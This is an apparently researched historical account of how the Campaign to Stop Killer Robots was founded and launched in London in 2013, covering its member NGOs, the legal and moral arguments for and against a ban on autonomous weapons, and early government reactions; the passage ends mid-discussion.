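# The 2013 launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and the organisations that founded it

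## From scientists' warnings to an NGO coalition, 2009 to early 2013

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that seeks a treaty against weapons able to select and attack targets without human intervention. Seven NGOs agreed to form it in New York on 19 October 2012, and it launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013. Now called Stop Killer Robots, the coalition told a committee of the UN General Assembly in October 2025 that it spoke for more than 270 organisations in over 70 countries (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

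### The weapons, the law and the earlier bans

In 2013 the campaign called the weapons it wanted to ban "fully autonomous weapons", though they were popularly known as "killer robots". In the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' launch press release, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, distinguished them from a self-willed Terminator. He meant a computer-directed weapon that, once launched, finds and attacks targets with no further human involvement.

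Much of the debate classifies weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop, terms that Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) explains clearly. A human is in the loop if the weapon needs a person's command to select a target and fire, as the armed drones of the time did. A human is on the loop if the weapon selects and fires by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. The human is out of the loop if the weapon does both without any human input. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if the human was out of the loop, or if the supervisor had so little control that the supervision was nominal. It exempted defences such as the American Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which it said run a fixed routine against incoming missiles and rockets. The exemption spared the campaign a dispute over equipment already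 in service, though the difference between "automatic" and "autonomous" is a matter of degree.

The legal case rested on two duties in international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Distinction requires attackers to tell soldiers from civilians and to aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Wareham (2013) recorded Sharkey's argument in *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*. Sharkey said that robots can discriminate up to a point but lack the judgment to tell a soldier from a civilian, and that weighing proportionality takes a human commander's experience and common sense.

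The founders already had a method they called humanitarian disarmament, meaning arms control that starts from the protection of civilians. NGO coalitions push for new rules, and sympathetic governments make them law. This approach had produced the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines and the 2008 convention banning cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Several of the founders had worked on both. Jody Williams had coordinated the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with it. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who became the new campaign's coordinator, had been Williams's assistant there in 1996 and 1997, according to Just Security's *Mary Wareham*. Thomas Nash of the British group Article 36 had coordinated the NGO coalition against cluster munitions from 2004 to 2011.

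The 1995 ban on blinding lasers was a better precedent for a campaign against fully autonomous weapons than the bans on landmines and cluster bombs. Landmines and cluster bombs had killed and maimed people for years before states banned them, but nobody had yet used a fully autonomous weapon, so a campaign had no survivors to bring before diplomats. States banned blinding lasers before they reached the battlefield, in a protocol negotiated within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. Steve Goose, director of the arms division at Human Rights Watch, attributed the ban to revulsion at the idea of a weapon designed to blind people permanently, and he expected the same reaction to machines that choose whom to kill.

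### From Sheffield to New York

Before the NGOs took up the issue, the physicist Jürgen Altmann, the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, and Sharkey met in Sheffield in September 2009, one of them remotely, and founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) recall in *Armed military robots* that autonomous weapons had been appearing in the US forces' planning documents since the early 2000s, but governments had held no international discussion of them.

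ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) covered a wider range of weapons than the later campaign but called only for a discussion of arms control. It proposed discussing a prohibition on autonomous armed systems, limits on remotely controlled ones, a ban on putting nuclear weapons on unmanned vehicles, and a ban on robot weapons in space. In autumn 2010, twenty-one participants in a Berlin workshop went further and signed a statement that a future arms control regime should prohibit autonomous armed robots. Others did not sign, some because their employers' rules prevented it, and the published text records disagreement over ethics and political strategy as well as wording. Of the 2009 proposals, the later coalition kept only the one on autonomous weapons.

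Few people paid attention to the warnings. The Register (2010), a British technology news site, wrote of the Berlin meeting that "nobody serious has paid Sharkey and his robofear concerns any attention". Sharkey told the London conference in 2013 that the work had mostly felt like "shouting down a wind tunnel". But the campaign's timeline, Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far*, records that the British NGO Landmine Action backed the idea of a treaty before ICRAC existed, and that Philip Alston, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, asked for urgent attention to military robots before the Berlin workshop.

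Interest among disarmament campaigners grew in 2011. In April Williams published an article in the *International Journal of Intelligence Ethics* calling for a ban on "fully autonomous attack and kill robotic weapons". She had come across the research while writing about drones, and she said it horrified her so much that she began sounding out other NGOs. In May the Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi, now PAX, published a report on the ethics and law of drones and robots in war. Richard Moyes, a veteran of the cluster munition campaign and later of Article 36, had meanwhile approached ICRAC and was discussing its concerns with other groups. Human Rights Watch also approached ICRAC in February 2012.

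Article 36 then called for a ban, in March 2012 according to both its *Killer robots debate gets serious* and the campaign's press release. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who studies advocacy campaigns, writing that November, dated the call to April, but the organisation's own date is probably more reliable. Article 36 also describes itself as the first NGO to call for an international ban. That claim needs some qualification, given Landmine Action's earlier support for a treaty and the Berlin text of 2010.

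The argument behind the call, at least, was new. In *Ban autonomous armed robots*, Bolton, Nash and Moyes compared the weapons to landmines. Both respond to a signal with force, a mine to the pressure of a foot and an autonomous robot perhaps to a shape on an infrared sensor. In both cases, they wrote, "it is killing by machine". They wanted a red line at fully autonomous targeting, but conceded that missile defence might need separate thought. The comparison has the advantage of not depending on how clever the machine is.

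Human Rights Watch convened the meeting that created the coalition in New York on 19 October 2012. In *Passing the Baton*, Wareham, the former coordinator, remembers a dozen activists from a handful of organisations agreeing to start a campaign with no money, staff or website. Human Rights Watch also held a Humanitarian Disarmament Campaigns Summit in the city over the next two days, on the twentieth anniversary of the landmine campaign. UNODA (2012), the UN's disarmament office, counted more than ninety representatives at the summit and 31 signatories to its closing communiqué.

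It is less clear how far that wider gathering took up killer robots. According to the campaign's timeline, representatives of 40 NGOs committed at the summit to act against fully autonomous weapons. But the summit's communiqué, *Working together to advance humanitarian disarmament* (Humanitarian Disarmament Campaigns Summit, 2012), refers only to "existing and emerging issues" and never mentions the weapons. Human Rights Watch (2012) listed stopping them among its own priorities in its press release on the event. The signatories were more direct about procedure, writing that humanitarian disarmament had rarely come out of consensus decision-making. A year later the campaign was celebrating a mandate from the CCW, where any one state can block a decision.

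Some sources give seven founders and others nine. In Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning*, the coalition names the seven that met in October:

- Human Rights Watch
- ICRAC
- Article 36
- IKV Pax Christi
- Mines Action Canada, a coalition of Canadian NGOs that formed in 1994
- the Nobel Women's Initiative, which Williams and five other peace laureates had set up in 2006
- the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, whose main concern is weapons of mass destruction

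The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) and the Association for Aid and Relief Japan joined the steering committee, the campaign's leadership body, soon afterwards. WILPF had attended the summit that same weekend. Seven organisations therefore established the campaign, and nine led it at the launch. Altmann and his colleagues give an even shorter list, which leaves out Mines Action Canada, apparently by oversight.

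### A report and a directive, two days apart

On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*, a report of about fifty pages and the first detailed study of the subject by an NGO. In its summary that day, Human Rights Watch (2012) argued that killer robots would lack the human qualities that restrain the killing of civilians, whether or not the law depends on those qualities.

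The legal half of the argument concerned distinction and proportionality. A soldier has to read intentions to tell a frightened civilian from an enemy about to shoot, and Human Rights Watch held that a robot could not do this. The other half was that machines feel no compassion, and a ruler who ordered them to fire on his own people would not have to fear a mutiny. It was also unclear whether the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer should be held responsible if a robot killed unlawfully, and the law would not deter such killings if nobody was. Human Rights Watch and the clinic recommended a preemptive ban on the development, production and use of the weapons, to be agreed before they were in use, through a treaty and national laws. They did not ask for a ban on autonomous robots in general.

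Two days later the Pentagon issued the first public policy by any government on such weapons. Human Rights Watch wrote that the policy included a basic requirement for a human to be "in the loop" in decisions to use lethal force. The campaign was more cautious in its account of the first year, writing that the policy required this "according to some views".

The phrase "in the loop" appears nowhere in the directive itself, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The standard there is that a weapon's design must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate it, and the department did not define "appropriate". Three kinds of system could go through the ordinary approval process:

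- semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not, that engage only targets a person has selected
- human-supervised autonomous weapons that defend manned bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided they do not select people as targets
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, to equipment

Anything else, including a robot that picks out and kills people on its own, needed the approval of two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. All the conditions for that approval except the legal review could be waived for "urgent military operational need".

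The campaign's reading was therefore too generous. It has some basis, since no weapon on the ordinary route may choose a human target without a person's decision. But the second category permits weapons with a human only on the loop, supervising them, and the special route permits lethal weapons with no human in the loop at all. Human Rights Watch was more accurate elsewhere in the same review, where it described the policy as effectively a moratorium with waivers and noted that it would lapse within ten years unless renewed and did not bind the CIA. It also asked whether one operator supervising a dozen weapons would meet the standard of appropriate judgment.

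Others in the coalition's circle were more critical from the start. Article 36 objected that the US Department of Defense had not ruled the weapons out and had accepted machine decisions about force so long as the force was non-lethal. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, posted on ICRAC's website, wrote that the directive was at first glance a "stony rejection" of a ban. When the department updated the directive in January 2023, it kept the wording on human judgment, and Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that this wording was still ambiguous.

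### Did it take Human Rights Watch?

On the day *Losing Humanity* came out, Carpenter explained on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva why the issue was suddenly gaining momentum. She wrote that the involvement of Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross is the most important single factor in whether a weapons campaign becomes prominent worldwide. Human Rights Watch, she argued, would bring visibility and legitimacy, and publishing a full report showed a commitment of staff and money that a press release would not. The report had also separated autonomous weapons from drones and focused attention on civilians. She predicted that the issue would move to the centre of the humanitarian disarmament agenda.

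Her evidence came from an earlier paper, *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (Carpenter 2011), which compared two weapons that campaigners had taken up, landmines and blinding lasers, with two they had passed over, depleted uranium and autonomous weapons. She attributed the difference more to decisions inside the best-connected organisations than to states or the individuals who first raise an issue. The comparison covers only four cases, and the pattern could also fit the opposite explanation, that well-connected organisations choose the causes they think they can win.

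In 2012 one of her neglected weapons gained a powerful sponsor and promptly attracted attention, a fifth case of sorts that fits her account well. It is not a clean test, because the Pentagon published its policy in the same week. Officials may also have been ready anyway, since Wareham recalls government officials, including serving officers, asking where the campaign had been. Rosert and Sauer, in *How not to stop the killer robots*, found that governments agreed almost unanimously that NGOs were responsible for putting the subject on the UN's agenda. This supports the importance of the coalition but does not single out its largest member.

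In a comment on Carpenter's post, a reader she addressed as Mark accepted the goal but disputed the argument for it. He wrote that the law forbids civilian deaths that are excessive relative to the military gain, but does not require armies to minimise civilian deaths. If autonomous weapons brought a large military gain at little or no extra risk to civilians, he argued, the law would give no grounds for banning them, and under some assumptions they might harm fewer civilians than the alternatives. He also thought the report made many unsupported claims about what machines cannot do, and asked how well a robot must understand intentions and how well soldiers understand them. He called civilian protection "a weak foundation" for the movement and expected it to lead to codes of ethics and cautious deployment. He would have based the case on a right not to be killed by a machine's decision and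 on the danger that robots make war more likely.

The commenter was very probably Mark Gubrud, who had presented the first draft of ICRAC's Berlin text. Gubrud made the same case at greater length that day in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* (2012), stating it as his personal view. He added that because humans are imperfect too, the duty of distinction cannot require machines to be perfect, so a responsible commander may take some risk of error.

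Carpenter replied on tactical grounds. She wrote that campaigners choose the part of an argument most likely to move a given audience, that Human Rights Watch's mandate ties it to human rights and humanitarian law, and that other members would bring other reasons. This explains the choice of argument but does not answer the objection. Gubrud had the stronger argument on the substance, because the case for a ban weakens as robots improve if it rests on what they cannot do. Article 36 gave a similar warning when it advised against tying opposition too closely to claims about what machines will or will not be able to do. By the following April, Goose was still making the legal case but was telling the NGOs in London that the moral argument would be the one that succeeded.

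## The London launch, April 2013

Goose was speaking on 22 April 2013, the day before the public launch, at a conference in Amnesty International UK's Human Rights Action Centre. The conference was open to groups that only wanted to learn about the issue, though the organisers hoped those who came would endorse a ban (Article 36, *NGO Conference on Killer Robots, London, 22 April 2013*, 2013).

### The conference on 22 April

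Williams recalled that the landmine campaign had held its first NGO conference in London twenty years earlier, when people told the campaigners that a ban was impossible. People now called killer robots inevitable, and she expected a ban on them to be harder to win. Sharkey gave six reasons for concern, and five of them reappeared in some form in the next day's launch statement. The statement left out his concern about swarms. If each side's robots ran secret software, he argued, nobody could know how the programs would react to each other, and they might start a conflict by accident.

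According to Wareham's record, Goose doubted that campaigners could stop the general move towards autonomy, but he thought they could make governments set a limit before it removed human control. It helped that no government had an explicit policy of pursuing the weapons. Goose had also met military officers who disliked the idea because they regarded life-and-death decisions as their own job.

The morning's four workshops dealt with why a ban was needed, covering the technology, the law, the ethics and the arguments of opponents. The afternoon sessions dealt with how to get one, covering national campaigning, outreach to governments, communications and research. People at the legal workshop wanted the campaign to look beyond war to policing and human rights law, so that no state could escape a ban by denying that it was in an armed conflict. The outreach group also wanted a ban "under any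 circumstances". The launch statement, issued the next day, used narrower wording about decisions "on the battlefield".

Roughly 60 people from roughly 30 organisations attended the conference. The records don't allow a more exact count, because the figures in the campaign's own documents differ. Wareham, writing that August, gave 65 people from 30 groups, while the campaign's launch statement gave 60 people from 33 NGOs in ten countries. The list of participants in Wareham's report matches neither, with 57 people from 31 organisations and one academic guest. Four of the 31 were observers, not NGOs. The campaign released its statement the morning after the conference, so its figures may come from registrations, but that is a guess. Its count of ten countries is about right, since Wareham mentions nine and her list adds an Egyptian NGO.

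Wareham marked 13 of the groups as members of the campaign. Eight of them sat on the steering committee, and the other five were Amnesty International, the American peace group CODEPINK, Facing Finance from Germany, Handicap International, and Protection from Egypt. The other 14 NGOs that attended, including Oxfam and Save the Children UK, had not joined. WILPF, the ninth member of the steering committee, is missing from the list, but the list is seven names short of 65, so someone from WILPF may have attended. WILPF's disarmament programme, Reaching Critical Will, published a report on the launch, *Campaigners call for urgent ban on killer robots*.

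### The public launch on 23 April

On Tuesday morning Nash chaired a press conference at the Frontline Club, near Paddington station, where Williams, Sharkey and Goose spoke. The campaigners then went to Parliament Square for photographs. *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London* (Article 36, 2013) reports that a talking robot named David Wreckham handed out bumper stickers to tourists there. *Killer Robots in the Cross-hairs of New NGO Campaign* (Fortune, 2013) describes the life-size machine standing beside a Nobel laureate and "a ponytailed professor of robotics".

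Eleven organisations used the occasion to deliver a letter to the prime minister, David Cameron. The signatories included Amnesty International UK, Drone Wars UK, the Methodist Church and the legal charity Reprieve. In the letter, which Article 36 (2013) published, they asked the government to clarify its position, to disclose any development of fully autonomous weapons already under way in Britain, and to work for a treaty banning them. They said such weapons were "currently under development in several countries". The day before, Goose had more cautiously told the conference that precursors existed but that no prototypes were on the verge of full production.

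In the afternoon, Martin Caton MP chaired a meeting of the All Party Parliamentary Group on Weapons and Protection of Civilians, where the campaigners briefed parliamentarians. Lord West, a retired admiral, called the idea of artificial intelligence choosing targets and delivering weapons "quite abhorrent" and wanted it made illegal worldwide. Lord Harris said that "the human element is key" and that people should not confuse the weapons with drones. The coalition's *Campaign launch in London* presented both peers as new allies. West was the more valuable ally, given his career. Harris and Caton had already put written questions to the government about autonomous weapons in March.

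### The case for a ban and the case against

In its launch statement, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots demanded that states adopt a "comprehensive" ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, through an international treaty together with national laws and other measures. Including development and production mattered because international humanitarian law mostly governs how armies use weapons, and the campaign wanted to stop these weapons before any existed.

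The statement included the moral objection that Goose was counting on, in a quotation from Williams and in a sentence against letting machines make lethal decisions. But the four concerns that the campaign then detailed were legal and practical: robots' lack of human judgment, a gap in accountability, an arms race, and the risk that going to war would become easier.

The founders knew that opponents had answers to all of them. Goose and Nash had run a conference workshop on opposition to the ban, where participants sorted the likely opponents into groups. One group was "bloggers and media hacks", mainly academics and lawyers, who might not favour killer robots but thought a ban was the wrong remedy.

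Two American law professors who had served in the State and Defense Departments, Kenneth Anderson of American University and Matthew Waxman of Columbia, argued in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a ban on autonomous weapons would not work and might do harm. Their paper was online by 15 April, when International Law Reporter's *Anderson & Waxman* (2013) announced it, so they were answering *Losing Humanity* and ICRAC rather than the launch itself. A few weeks later they applied the same arguments to the new campaign in Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, where they said they agreed entirely that states should regulate the weapons and disagreed only about how.

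On judgment, the campaign repeated the founders' argument about distinction and proportionality, and concluded that the weapons "would not meet the requirements of the laws of war". Human Rights Watch (2013), which coordinated the campaign, was more cautious in its own release that day, calling the weapons unlikely to comply "in the most common contemporary battlefield environments".

The qualification matters because Anderson and Waxman built much of their case on the other environments. A robot that attacks submarines, or only other machines, may seldom meet a civilian. Early systems could also follow crude, strict rules, such as never firing when a person is within a set distance of the target. The professors accepted that machines might never be good enough for a crowded city, but they objected to treating this as certain when research on machine decision-making was only a couple of decades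 old. Soldiers also panic and take revenge, and a machine that made fewer mistakes than they do would save lives.

The NGOs had heard this one coming. If robots proved better at protecting civilians, the workshop on opposition noted, there might even be a moral duty to use them. The participants had several replies:

- Nash's group asked whether there was a deeper moral boundary against handing decisions to kill over to machines, and suggested that software might never resolve such legal judgments predictably.
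- The legal workshop favoured precaution, which meant not waiting to find out whether the technology would turn out well.
- Asaro, reporting on the ethics workshop, thought dangerous systems much more likely to spread than safe ones, but preferred to argue from rights. To let a machine decide whether to take away someone's right to life is wrong, on this view, however well it performs.

Asaro's argument from rights was the strongest of these because it does not depend on a forecast. The precautionary reply does, and Anderson and Waxman also objected that if states ban development, nobody will ever learn what benefits they gave up. They had less to say against the argument from rights, which they conceded "stops with a moral principle that one either accepts or does not accept". They answered that what matters is how reliably a weapon behaves, whether a human or a machine controls it. They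 also expected attitudes to change as people came to trust driverless cars and robot surgeons. That is possible, but unlike a passenger in a driverless car, the target of a weapon has not consented.

The campaign repeated the argument in *Losing Humanity* that it was unclear who would be held responsible for an unlawful killing by a robot, and warned that victims would see nobody punished. Anderson and Waxman replied that prosecuting individuals is only one way to enforce the laws of war, and that the state or armed group as a whole has traditionally borne the main responsibility. They added that commanders who deployed a robot recklessly would still be liable. The NGOs' own legal workshop had listed state responsibility for further study.

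Sharkey told the conference that military commanders did not want the weapons because they knew they would have to answer for what the machines did. Their reluctance supported the campaign's case, but if they were right about having to answer for the machines, the accountability gap was smaller than the campaign feared.

The campaign also feared that once one country deployed the weapons, others would abandon their restraint, and that investment and new military doctrine would soon make the process hard to reverse. Goose added that governments would not wait decades for good artificial intelligence and could rush out crude software on existing platforms. Anderson and Waxman shared much of this worry. They wrote that a lawful autonomous weapon is hard to build for difficult conditions, but "autonomous and unlawful is easy". However, they drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that the countries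 most likely to build the weapons would pay least attention to a treaty and that law-abiding states would need advanced defences against them.

Workshop participants were familiar with the argument that rivals will build the weapons anyway. They answered that if Britain really had no plans for such weapons, it had an interest in setting a standard for everyone else as early as possible. That might persuade Britain, but it would do little about a rival that ignored the standard. Brian Wood of Amnesty International addressed this problem more directly in the closing session. Dozens of countries had made landmines, which are simple devices, whereas he counted five researching robotic weapons: the United States, Israel, Russia, China and South Korea. He said those five would have to come to see a ban as the safest way to protect themselves, perhaps because the technology would be easy to steal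 or hack and would spread quickly.

The last of the four concerns was that governments would go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers. Raising it more or less conceded the opponents' point that robots spare soldiers, and the workshop's participants admitted that this point could be compelling in countries anxious to avoid casualties. They replied by asking whether soldiers or civilians should bear the risks of war. Anderson and Waxman answered the concern itself more harshly, arguing that giving up a technology that protects people, in order to keep politicians reluctant to go to war, meant holding those people "hostages". They also pointed out that the same objection applies to drones and high-altitude bombing. They were right, and the campaign was not asking for a ban on either. The hostage charge is weaker, since it depends on the robots actually protecting people,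 civilians included.

Opponents also argued that existing law suffices and that nobody could verify a ban. Participants answered the first argument by saying that states had often banned weapons that the general rules failed to control. Those at the legal workshop added that a special treaty would stigmatise the weapons more strongly and would cover production as well as use. Anderson and Waxman preferred to rely on the legal review that states must give any new weapon under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the article after which the British NGO is named. But Britain does not publish its reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how strict they are.

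The NGOs' answers were weakest on verification. A state could install the forbidden software at the last minute, and an inspector might be unable to tell an almost autonomous weapon from a fully autonomous one. Workshop participants replied only that there would be ways to check and that other treaties offered models. That afternoon the research group put "how to verify a ban" on its list of topics needing work. Nash told the plenary that his group "did not always have a 'slam-dunk' answer", and his report ended with further objections that it left unanswered, including that the weapons might never exist and that there were more pressing problems.

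### First reactions

Much of the press coverage drew on science fiction. AFP's *Rights group launches campaign to ban 'killer robots'* (2013) opened with "Terminator-style" machines, a comparison Sharkey had rejected in the launch statement, and credited the coalition to Human Rights Watch alone. IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines* credited it to Article 36 and warned of "self-aware" robots, which nobody in the campaign was predicting. The article also described Article 36's criticism of British policy in some detail.

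The BBC's *Campaigners call for international ban on 'killer robots'* was more sober. It noted that the weapons did not yet exist and that some scientists thought existing laws were enough to regulate them. Williams told the BBC that the public conscience was horrified and that normal people found the weapons repulsive. She may have been right, but the conference had just listed polling data as something the campaign could use to make that case, which suggests it still needed evidence.

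The Ministry of Defence told journalists that it had no plans to replace skilled military personnel with fully autonomous systems. It acknowledged that the Royal Navy's Phalanx guns could fire at incoming missiles automatically, but said that a human operator "oversees the entire engagement". The Phalanx example did not answer the campaign's case, because Human Rights Watch had already exempted that system. But it showed that, at least for defence against missiles, the ministry accepted an operator supervising the weapon without ordering each shot.

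The main complaint in Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), a press release issued on the day of the launch, was already about how much control a human must have. In March a defence minister, Lord Astor, had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 welcomed the promise but found three problems with the policy. The government had not defined human control, so the phrase might cover a person who merely launches a machine that then picks its own targets. Nothing stopped Britain or British companies from developing the weapons later. Ministers were also refusing a ban because they considered existing law sufficient.

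The best evidence for the NGO's case was the ministry's own 2011 doctrine note. *Killer Robots*, a longer paper that Article 36 published with the launch, quoted a passage from the note about an unmanned aircraft that finds targets and reports them to a supervisor. The ministry had written that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and that this would be "entirely legal" if the system could apply the laws of war properly. The ministry expected that to be very difficult. Still, if the law permits such an attack, it does not guarantee human control, and Lord Astor's promise was a policy that a later government could drop.

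The government's position changed little. In June the Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt told the Commons that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them", according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013). He added that where defensive systems ran automatically, a person was always involved in setting their parameters. Article 36 had said in April that this was not enough. Burt then wrote a letter supporting international discussions. Article 36's *Letter from UK Government reiterates position on killer robots* reported that he had also stressed the government's wish to keep the option of developing the technology in future.

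## How the founding organisations divided the work and agreed a message

The nine organisations on the steering committee made the campaign's main decisions, and Wareham ran it from day to day. In its launch statement, the campaign invited any NGO, community group or professional association to join if it supported the ban and was willing to work for it.

People at the London conference saw the coalition, like those against landmines and cluster bombs, as an umbrella for national campaigns that each worked in their own way. Few national campaigns existed yet, and groups that coordinated within a country mostly had looser networks. Britain's members were lobbying the government together by 2016, according to Article 36's *UK should clarify policy, support new law on autonomous weapons*. By 2022 the United Nations Association was providing them with their own coordinator, according to UNA-UK's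 *UK Stop Killer Robots*. The association had sent someone to the London conference but had not joined the campaign then.

The campaign worked on the understanding that "silence is consent". Wareham used the phrase about the conference's workshop reports, which would feed into the first work plan, so anyone who thought a report was wrong had to speak up. The rule let a committee of nine act for a growing coalition without polling it each time, though it probably favoured groups with the staff to read every draft. But participants seem to have wanted firm leadership, as those at the workshop on national campaigning told the committee not to be afraid to coordinate. Any activist could join the campaign's email list, even if their organisation had not endorsed the ban.

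### Who did what

Human Rights Watch and Article 36 did most of the work at the launch. The London conference had eight workshops with two leaders each. People from those two organisations and Harvard's law clinic filled eleven of the sixteen places, ICRAC and IKV Pax Christi filled two each, and Mines Action Canada filled one. The nine people the campaign offered to journalists came from only four of the founders: Human Rights Watch, ICRAC, Article 36 and the Nobel Women's Initiative.

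Human Rights Watch supplied the coordinator, handled the international press and wrote legal papers with the Harvard clinic. Its senior arms researcher, Bonnie Docherty, also taught at the clinic. The two organisations gave diplomats a memorandum, *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), for the Geneva talks of April 2016.

Article 36 hosted the launch, dealt with the British press and developed much of the coalition's policy language. It also continued to press the British government, briefing members of Parliament before one round of talks (Article 36, 2015) and taking part in a roundtable with officials. Participants saw some benefit in collecting Britain's scattered statements in one place, according to Article 36's *Roundtable on UK position on autonomous weapons systems*.

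ICRAC provided the technical expertise. At the time of the launch, Sharkey was coordinating a statement by scientists against the weapons. ICRAC also gave the campaign a link to the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose head of arms unit, Kathleen Lawand, gave the keynote address at ICRAC's annual meeting in London in April 2016.

The Nobel Women's Initiative contributed Williams, the campaign's best-known speaker. She was working on a letter from Nobel Peace laureates and planned to extend it to organisations that had won the prize. Miriam Struyk of the Dutch group IKV Pax Christi helped lead the workshops on ethics and on communications. In 2014 the group published *Deadly Decisions*, which set out eight objections to killer robots. Paul Hannon of Mines Action Canada and Laura Boillot of Article 36 led the discussion of national campaigning.

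The other three founders had less visible jobs in London. WILPF's Reaching Critical Will programme reported on the launch. Pugwash sent two people to the conference and the Association for Aid and Relief Japan sent its director, but neither ran a workshop or supplied a spokesperson. The launch statement described their earlier work. The Japanese group had played a central part in persuading Japan to ban landmines, and Pugwash had long promoted dialogue on weapons of mass destruction. Their contacts were probably what the campaign most needed from them at that stage. Participants wanted more work with faith leaders and military veterans, but the conference report does not name anyone to do it.

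### The name

Most people at the communications workshop were comfortable with the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". They found it powerful and confrontational, and they preferred "stop" to "ban". But the wording still varied. The campaign's Twitter account was @BanKillerRobots, and Wood thanked everyone who had persuaded Amnesty to join the "Campaign to Ban Killer Robots". Some participants thought the logo was boring, but Wareham reported that it would stay.

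The name "killer robots" risked inviting ridicule. A columnist in The Irish Times (*A very serious issue lies behind the 'killer robots' mockery*) accepted that it would attract more attention than "autonomous weapons" but doubted that it helped the cause, because people might treat the subject as a joke or even look forward to a future like their favourite films.

Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed the campaign's main events to study its link with science fiction for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). She had already given a shorter account in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014). Journalists were comparing military robots to the Terminator by 2007, she wrote, and NGOs at first turned ICRAC away for fear that people would dismiss the issue as science fiction. They could not escape the comparison, and using the name "killer robots" themselves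 was a way to deal with it. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of humanitarian disarmament, borrowed the advice "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor" from a character in *Game of Thrones*.

The campaigners then tried to avoid Hollywood associations in the rest of their work. They chose gears and crosshairs for the logo and a friendly robot as the mascot, and they used the term "fully autonomous weapons" with governments. Carpenter found that at the Geneva meeting in May 2014 it was defenders of the weapons who brought up science fiction, to dismiss the campaign's case as hype.

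Carpenter also had survey evidence against the charge of scaremongering. A University of Massachusetts survey in May 2013 found Americans equally opposed to using such weapons whether the question used the term "killer robots" or "autonomous weapons". Half the sample answered questions about films, including *The Terminator*, before giving their opinion, and this made no significant difference either. Most opponents gave moral reasons when asked why. But in a post on the survey, Carpenter acknowledged that the label seemed to affect media coverage.

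The survey is good evidence that the name did not create the public's fear, but it does not show whether the name made diplomats take the subject less seriously. Critics such as Rosert and Sauer worried that it did. They thought the term made the issue seem like science fiction, and that opponents used this to argue the talks were premature. Carpenter's observations in Geneva suggest that their worry had some basis.

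### Drones, definitions and timing

Several people at the London conference worked on armed drones, including Chris Cole of Drone Wars UK, Medea Benjamin of CODEPINK and Jennifer Gibson of Reprieve. Even so, the campaign decided not to seek a ban on armed drones. Wareham promised to be careful with the wording and asked anyone uncomfortable with a statement to email her. She called the issue an evolving part of the campaign that nobody would resolve overnight.

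Leaving drones out followed from the campaign's argument, because a person still chose the target and decided when to fire. It was also practical, since a ban on armed drones could hardly have been preemptive when, according to Sharkey, 76 countries already had drone technology. But the campaign might seem to approve of drones. Asaro admitted that the case against removing humans could make weapons with humans in the loop sound "good", and that this made it harder to build a coalition. He answered that members could still oppose drones on other grounds, and that a ban on autonomous weapons would eventually affect debates about drones too. This evidently satisfied Drone Wars UK and Reprieve, which signed the letter to Cameron the next day.

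The campaign also put off defining the weapons in legal terms. Docherty reported from the legal workshop that a definition would be premature, since negotiators usually agree on definitions at the end of treaty talks. The delay was sensible diplomacy and avoided losing allies over details. But the national campaigners wanted to know exactly what they were asking for, and Wood said Amnesty would have to explain to its members what the weapons were.

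The technical workshop had shown how much was still open besides the question of policing:

- whether the ban should cover non-lethal force
- whether attacking an unmanned machine was different from attacking a person
- whether the "robot" might really be a network of computers, sensors and weapons in different places

Campaigners also needed a way to talk about weapons that did not yet exist. Participants in the communications workshop noted that science fiction had already given everyone a picture of a killer robot. They suggested using infographics and pictures of the people behind the movement and of potential victims. A participant in the national campaigning workshop recommended studying environmental groups, which also campaign against harm that may come years later.

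It was harder to say how soon armies might acquire the weapons. Goose told the conference it might take 5, 10, 20 or even 30 years, depending partly on how the weapons were defined. Wareham said the campaign needed a better answer. By April 2016 Human Rights Watch was giving diplomats a more urgent-sounding but hardly more precise estimate: according to experts in artificial intelligence, developers could produce the weapons "within years, not decades".

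### The red light and the ship

Moyes reported that participants in the technical workshop broadly agreed on keeping human control over attacks, but found it much harder to decide what counted as control. They discussed the case of a person who presses a fire button whenever a red light goes on, and that of a ship's system that shoots down incoming missiles with a very high degree of autonomy.

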